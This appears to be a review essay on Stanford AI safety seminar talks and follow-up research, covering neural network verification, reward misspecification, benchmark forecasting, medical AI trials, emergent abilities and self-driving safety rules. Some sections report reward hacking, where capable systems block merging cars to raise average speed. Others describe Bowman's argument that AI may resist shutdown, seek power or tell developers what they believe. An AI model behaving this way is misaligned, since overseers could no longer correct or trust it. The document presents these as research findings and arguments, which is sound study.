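Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* and bounded the output of the whole of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which they believe nobody had done before. But they allowed only tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word, about 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word in their calibration. Replacing one word with another is far outside that range. The bounds also depend on an error estimate from sampled inputs, with a safety margin added, so they are weaker than a full mathematical proof.

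Current language models are far larger. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the competition's largest network and 13 million times as many as its larger transformer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied language models with up to about two billion parameters and had to verify them one layer at a time because the tools could not handle a whole model.

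Verifiers can check a small filter placed in front of a language model. One competition category has two such filters, each with about 4,000 parameters. One detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the filter should give the same answer for every point in a box around the sentence and its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them it found a point where the filter gives the wrong answer. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs start from the list of numbers, so they don't cover the language model that produced it.

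### Studying future AI with today's systems

Steinhardt began by observing that machine-learning systems sometimes change behaviour abruptly when developers add parameters and training data. (Koyejo's 2023 talk questioned whether these abrupt changes are real.) If such jumps occur, extending today's trends isn't enough to predict how a future system will behave. Steinhardt argued that researchers can still prepare by running controlled experiments on current systems. They can build a series of increasingly capable systems, see where the behaviour changes, and test safety methods on both sides of the change.

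In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used reinforcement learning to train systems on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic policy, managing a diabetic patient's blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They defined the true goal for each task, then trained the systems on slightly wrong versions of it, nine across the four tasks. They also varied the systems' abilities, for example by using larger networks or training for longer.

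In one traffic task, the true goal was short journey times, but the reward was a high average speed. Smaller networks let cars merge from a slip road onto the motorway, but larger ones learned to stop them from merging so that motorway traffic could keep moving fast. Suppose ten cars would average 25 m/s if they all merged. If one waits on the slip road and the other nine drive at 30 m/s, the average rises to 27 m/s, although the waiting car never arrives.

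With five of the nine wrong rewards, the more capable systems did worse on the true goal. In four cases the change was abrupt. The team chose rewards they thought might cause trouble, and the simulations were simple, so these counts are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But the results show that a flawed reward can look harmless in a weak system and fail in a stronger one. The team also tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing a system with a trusted one, with mixed results.

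### Forecasts for the MATH benchmark

In August 2021, Steinhardt's group hired the forecasting company Hypermind to predict AI progress. Its forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. Steinhardt published the first year's results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

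| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model announced at the end of June, six weeks after Steinhardt's talk. The forecasters had expected a score of about 52%, close to Minerva's, but not until June 2025, three years later. Even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt by being so optimistic.

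By January 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was scoring 97.3% on a widely used sample of 500 MATH problems. MATH and MMLU are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. In 2026, AI systems are proving open conjectures in mathematics.

Robustness to attack, the one benchmark where the forecasters were too optimistic, has improved far more slowly. The best CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench in 2024 was 75.28%, less than nine percentage points above the 2022 result. Four benchmarks are too few to judge forecasters by, but the contrast matters for safety because abilities grew faster than resistance to attack.

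### Privacy and shortcuts in language models

Hashimoto's talk covered two weaknesses of language models. The first was that a model can memorise personal details from its training data and repeat them. Hashimoto had worked on a remedy with Tramèr, one of the 2018 speakers. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues adapted existing language models to new tasks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training. With suitable settings, larger models did better than smaller ones, although many researchers had expected the noise to ruin them. The privacy guarantee covers only the data used for the adaptation, not the original training text. The second weakness was brittleness. A model may rely on a shortcut, such as treating the mention of a minority group as a sign that a comment is abusive, and then fail when the shortcut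 no longer works.

### How companies test medical AI

Zou discussed trials of AI at Stanford and an analysis of medical AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The analysis, *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), covers 130 devices approved between 2015 and 2020.

Companies had tested 126 of the 130 devices only *retrospectively*, on data collected earlier. The other four had a *prospective* study, which follows new patients while the device is in use. None of those four was among the 54 devices that the team classed as high-risk. Ninety-three devices had no public report of testing at more than one hospital, and only 17 had results for separate groups of patients, such as women or older people. The team worked from the FDA's public summaries, so companies may have done more testing than these show.

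Retrospective tests can miss problems that arise when doctors ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one, or when a new hospital has different scanners and patients. Wu's team trained its own models to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays from one hospital, and the models were less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals.

Zou later took part in a prospective trial at the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. In *Blinded, Randomized Trial of Sonographer versus AI Cardiac Function Assessment* (2023), He, Kwan and colleagues gave cardiologists initial estimates of how well a patient's heart was pumping, without telling them whether each came from an AI system or a human technician. Across 3,495 scans, the cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the technicians'. The trial is much stronger evidence than a retrospective test, though it measured agreement with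 cardiologists and not whether patients got better.

Such trials remain rare. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined 903 devices and found reports of clinical performance studies for 505, of which 41 were prospective. About 5% of all the devices therefore had a prospective study, compared with 3% in the earlier analysis, although the two teams may have classified studies differently. For 218 devices, the documents stated that nobody had done a performance study.

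The FDA's list of approved AI devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions, which allows companies to sell more of these tools without FDA review. Tools sold without review may have no public FDA summary to analyse.

### Robots, cars, trust and policy

Kress-Gazit described *synthesis*, in which a computer builds a robot's controller from a formal list of requirements. These include safety requirements, such as never hitting a person, and *liveness* requirements, such as eventually delivering a parcel. The liveness requirements rule out a robot that stays safe by never moving.

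Lopez, from the self-driving car company Motional, asked how engineers can show that software with learned parts has an extremely low probability of failure, as the aviation and car industries require. Driggs-Campbell distinguished between roads, where the rules are clear enough for a program to search for failures, and less orderly places, where it is hard even to define a failure. A robot in those places can watch for anything unusual and treat it as a warning.

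Guestrin argued that trust in machine learning depends on clarity, competence and alignment. The recommended reading included Guestrin's work on explaining individual predictions and on testing language software as thoroughly as other software. Lue, from DeepMind, reviewed AI regulation and predicted how it would develop as AI systems became more general.

Bethke spoke on fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. The outline in Class Central's *The FATE of AI Ethics* includes software that tracks people's body positions, as an example of technology with both good and harmful uses. It also includes *model cards*, which are short documents that describe what a model is for and where it works badly.

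## The 2023 series: language models join robots and self-driving cars

The 2023 series began four months after ChatGPT's release. Bowman, Koyejo and Caliskan discussed language models, while Herbert, Shalev-Shwartz, Schwager and Fan discussed robots, cars and other moving machines.

| Date | Speaker | Affiliation in 2023 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April | Sylvia Herbert | UC San Diego | Guaranteeing safe control |
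| 12 April | Sam Bowman | NYU and Anthropic | The case for AI safety research |
| 19 April | Dewey Murdick | CSET, Georgetown | Policy lessons for developers |
| 26 April | Nigam Shah | Stanford Healthcare | Medical AI |
| 3 May | Shai Shalev-Shwartz | Mobileye | Rules for self-driving cars |
| 10 May | Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Emergent abilities |
| 17 May | Aylin Caliskan | Washington | Bias in AI |
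| 24 May | Emma Brunskill | Stanford | No title or abstract |
| 31 May | Mac Schwager | Stanford | Robot planning |
| 7 June | Chuchu Fan | MIT | Neural certificates |

Brunskill gave a recorded talk called "Responsible Reinforcement Learning" at another Stanford event that August, according to its agenda (Stanford, 2023). It is unknown whether the May session covered the same material.

### Bowman's case for AI safety research

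Bowman's abstract describes a research community concerned with future AI that has broadly human-level abilities. The community had developed mostly in philosophy departments and industry labs, and by 2023 it was turning to language models. Stanford's schedule includes a recommended blog post by Bowman that follows the talk fairly closely and gives the full argument.

Bowman argued that language models were improving fast and partly by accident. They had reached human-level scores on most of the respected language benchmarks of 2018 and 2019, and GPT-3 was good at learning a task from a few examples, though nobody had designed it to do so. Another decade or so at this rate could plausibly bring human-like performance in most aspects of language use, reasoning and planning. Such systems would be dangerous even if they weren't conscious and couldn't control a robot. For example, a government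 could use them to assign the equivalent of a censor to every citizen.

Systems might also pursue goals that their owners can't properly oversee. Bowman argued that most simple goals become dangerous if a system pursues them hard enough, because being switched off would prevent success and more power would make success more likely. For example, a system that cared only about a product's profits would do better if it could coerce customers and overpower regulators.

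To behave like this, a system needs to understand its own situation, including who operates it and how they think. Bowman saw no such understanding in the models of the time, which was only partly reassuring because it also made the problem harder to study. Suppose developers reward a model for answers they judge to be true. A model with little understanding of its situation may learn to tell the truth. A more aware model may learn to tell the developers what they already believe, which earns the same rewards until the developers are wrong about something.

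The risk therefore requires both systems that are capable enough and reasoning that people can't reliably check. One response would be to stop the relevant research everywhere, which would take unprecedented coordination and surveillance. Bowman preferred to develop methods for aligning powerful systems, get every capable developer to use those methods, and govern the people in charge. Only a couple of hundred researchers were working on this, and their funding was about 0.1% of the money going into faster AI progress.

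The step from simple goals to real systems is the most disputable. A program that maximises a single number has a reason to resist being switched off, but a language model first learns by imitating text, and it is unclear whether it pursues any goal so single-mindedly. *The Usefulness Ceiling* (2025) disputes the pace instead, arguing that AI will probably replace people much more slowly than the worst predictions suggest. A slower pace would give researchers more time but would not remove either of Bowman's two requirements.

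Researchers also disagree about what the field should cover. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They argue that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. By that definition, Caliskan's work on bias belongs to AI safety as much as Bowman's does. Bowman would probably not object, having promised in the abstract to connect alignment with concerns about language technology already in use.

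Bowman's forecast of capabilities now looks cautious. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions, above human experts. Bowman also expected people to use models as agents that build large pieces of software. One example is Vibecheck, the verification tool that researchers built with Claude Code.

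The warning about deception has held up too. Berti and colleagues review cases of deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and note that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave well beyond that task. This is a weaker claim than Bowman's, which is that capable systems with the wrong goals are likely to seek power. The requirement about opacity still holds, since the verification tools from Kolter's field cannot handle a whole modern language model.

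Some researchers have developed similar concerns. Carlini (2025) writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that he was not worried about the future of language models five years earlier, but that technical progress has since made him worried.

### Are emergent abilities a mirage?

People get less warning of new abilities if those abilities appear suddenly. Bowman's survey *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* includes the claim that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably. Four weeks after Bowman's talk, Koyejo argued that much of the suddenness comes from how researchers score the models.

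Tatsu Hashimoto, one of the 2022 speakers, co-wrote *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In three-digit addition, a well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

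Suppose an answer is five tokens long, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p⁵.

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a perfect answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Between the first two rows, accuracy per token rises by a little over half, but the chance of a perfect answer rises tenfold. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 3% chance of getting each question right will fail all 20 questions of a test more than half the time, and researchers may conclude that it lacks the ability entirely.

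The paper behind the talk, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways:

- They gave four models from the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems. Scores jumped when only perfect answers counted but rose smoothly when the team counted wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.
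- They reanalysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures how much probability a model gives the right answer.
- They created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. For example, they gave a network credit only if it classified every image in a group correctly.

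These tests show that a metric can create a jump, but not that every jump has this cause. The paper does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei replied that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Berti and colleagues add that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to grade a sum. If a model answers 2724 instead of 9724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. These are good reasons to care about exact answers, but they don't undermine Koyejo's point about forecasting, because a smoother measure can still show that a model is getting closer to answering exactly.

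Other replies challenge the explanation more directly. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models on two sets of exam questions at different points in training. Accuracy improved markedly once the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in two smoother metrics, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score.

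Koyejo's later paper with Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), found another limit by studying multiple-choice tests. On one science benchmark, the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it might write, closely tracked computing power for about 90% of questions. The figure dropped to 40% when the team compared the correct answer only with the other listed options. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how much probability a model will assign to the wrong options, and the Brier score doesn't solve that problem.

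The newest studies look at chance differences between training runs. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting values. On an addition task, models of the same size often split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer sums and one that hadn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

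*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces sudden jumps in ability to changes in a model's attention. The team studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right next token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply when the model learned where to direct its attention, for example to the previous token. Copying the new attention patterns into a version of the model from just before the jump gave it most of the ability. Each answer was a single token, so the p⁵ effect can't explain the jump.

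The smooth and sudden results are compatible. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of thousands of open models that found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks, as one would expect if individual runs jump at different points and averaging hides the jumps. The smooth average may offer little reassurance about safety, because a company that can afford only one run of its largest model may still be surprised by a jump. However, the experiments on random starts used small or partly retrained models, and it is uncertain how much the largest models vary between runs.

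### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In his abstract, Shalev-Shwartz asks how fast a car should drive on a residential road. Driving slower is safer but holds up traffic. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for making such trade-offs explicit.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that test driving alone can't establish safety. Human driving leads to about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer than a human driver, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

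RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash. No car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because on a busy motorway it can't escape every nearby car that might swerve into it. RSS has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum following distance is

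d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still be accelerating, at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.8 seconds, a = 2.5 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 16.8 metres and speeds up to 22 m/s before it starts to brake. It needs another 48.4 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 16.8 + 48.4 − 25 = 40.2 metres.

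If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures the rear car won't hit the front car in the meantime. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the guarantee lasts for the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this for movement along the road.

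The guarantee holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B, the rear car's brakes achieve b, and the sensors measure speeds and distances correctly. A more cautious B of 10 m/s² increases the gap to 45.2 metres. With no limit on B, the car would have to treat everything ahead as stationary and keep 65.2 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because these determine how much risk society accepts to keep traffic moving.

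In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the formula can miss a collision because it compares only where the cars end up. For example, suppose a front car at 20 m/s can brake at only 4 m/s², and the car behind it is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s². Ignoring response time, the front car stops in 50 metres and the rear car in 45, so the formula requires no gap between them. But the rear car would hit the front one before they stopped unless it started more than 8.3 metres behind. The original proof assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes, so it doesn't cover this case. Koopman's team proposed an extended formula that does.

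Their other criticism is harder to fix. Ice, slopes, bends and worn brakes all change the stopping distance, and a car can't measure them perfectly. If it always assumed it was on an icy hill, it would drive so cautiously that few people would want to use it. The team suggested dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own proof, but the car could still choose the wrong category. Weast worked for Intel, Mobileye's parent company, so this review came partly from the model's supporters.

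RSS can also misjudge blame. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that a car may break the rules in a way that helps other road users.

The call for agreed assumptions had some effect. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. Weast chaired the working group for more than two years, according to an IEEE status report. Researchers also still use RSS. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes it as a backup that takes control when the main driving system gets too close to danger. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses it as one of three reference models for deciding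 whether a car could have avoided a simulated crash.

### Control barrier functions and neural certificates

RSS gives engineers a ready-made formula, but many robots have no simple equivalent. Herbert and Fan discussed ways to find one.

A *control barrier function* gives each state of a system a number, h, which is negative in every forbidden state. Wherever h is zero or more, the controller must have an action available that satisfies

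rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all. A system that starts with h above zero and always obeys the condition therefore never reaches a forbidden state.

Take the car from Tomlin's 2018 talk, which is approaching a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². A suitable function is h = distance − speed²/10, the room left over after an emergency stop. With α = 0.5 and a speed of 10 m/s, the condition works out as follows:

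| Distance to wall | h | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | Not accelerate |
| 12 m | 2 | Brake at 4.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 m | 0 | Brake at 5 m/s² |

Tomlin's safety controller took over suddenly at the boundary of the safe set, whereas a barrier function restricts the car gradually.

Finding the function is the hard part. An engineer might guess h = distance − speed²/5, which is valid but twice as cautious as necessary. Another guess, h = distance − speed, is invalid. At 10 m/s it treats 10 metres as the limit, but to keep h from falling there the car would have to brake at 10 m/s², twice its maximum. Herbert warns in the abstract that hand-tuned and data-driven functions are often too conservative or invalid.

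Reachability analysis finds the largest safe set directly but takes far more computation. Herbert's "control barrier-value function" combines the two approaches. Engineers start with an approximate barrier function, and a reachability calculation corrects it step by step. A good first approximation can save some of the computation. In the example, the calculation would expand the overly cautious boundary from speed²/5 to speed²/10. The controller can also use the result to determine which actions are safe.

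Fan's approach is to train a neural network to be the barrier function, at the same time as a second network learns to control the machine. The program samples many states and penalises both networks when

- h is negative in a state where the machine should be able to operate,
- h is zero or more in a forbidden state, or
- the controller's action makes h fall too fast.

For example, suppose the certificate gives h = 2 for the car 12 metres from the wall. With α = 0.5, h may fall by at most 1 per second. If the controller brakes at only 3 m/s², h falls by 4 per second, and the excess of 3 becomes a penalty. Training can reduce this penalty by making the controller brake harder or by changing the certificate. The other penalty, for negative h in normal operating states, keeps training from producing a certificate that classifies every state as unsafe.

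A low penalty at the sampled states doesn't prove that the conditions always hold, because a state between two samples may violate them. Engineers still have to check the conditions for every state in the range, for instance with the kind of bound propagation that Kolter described in 2022. If they find a counterexample, they can add it to the training data and try again. A successful check covers only the mathematical model of the machine, so they also need evidence that the real machine behaves like the model.

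### Bias, hospitals, policy and robot maps

Caliskan showed how language models pick up human prejudices from text. When ChatGPT translated two Turkish sentences that used a gender-neutral pronoun, it wrote "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

Shah argued that an accurate model is useful in medicine only if the hospital has the staff to act on the predictions and the treatment does more good than harm. Murdick introduced the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, and drew lessons for AI developers from its work. The recommended reading included a report on attackers who tamper with shared machine-learning resources.

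Schwager described robots that navigate with a neural radiance field, a network that stores a three-dimensional scene and can generate realistic views of it from new angles. Schwager's group used one to plan collision-free paths and to work out a robot's position and movement from its camera images.
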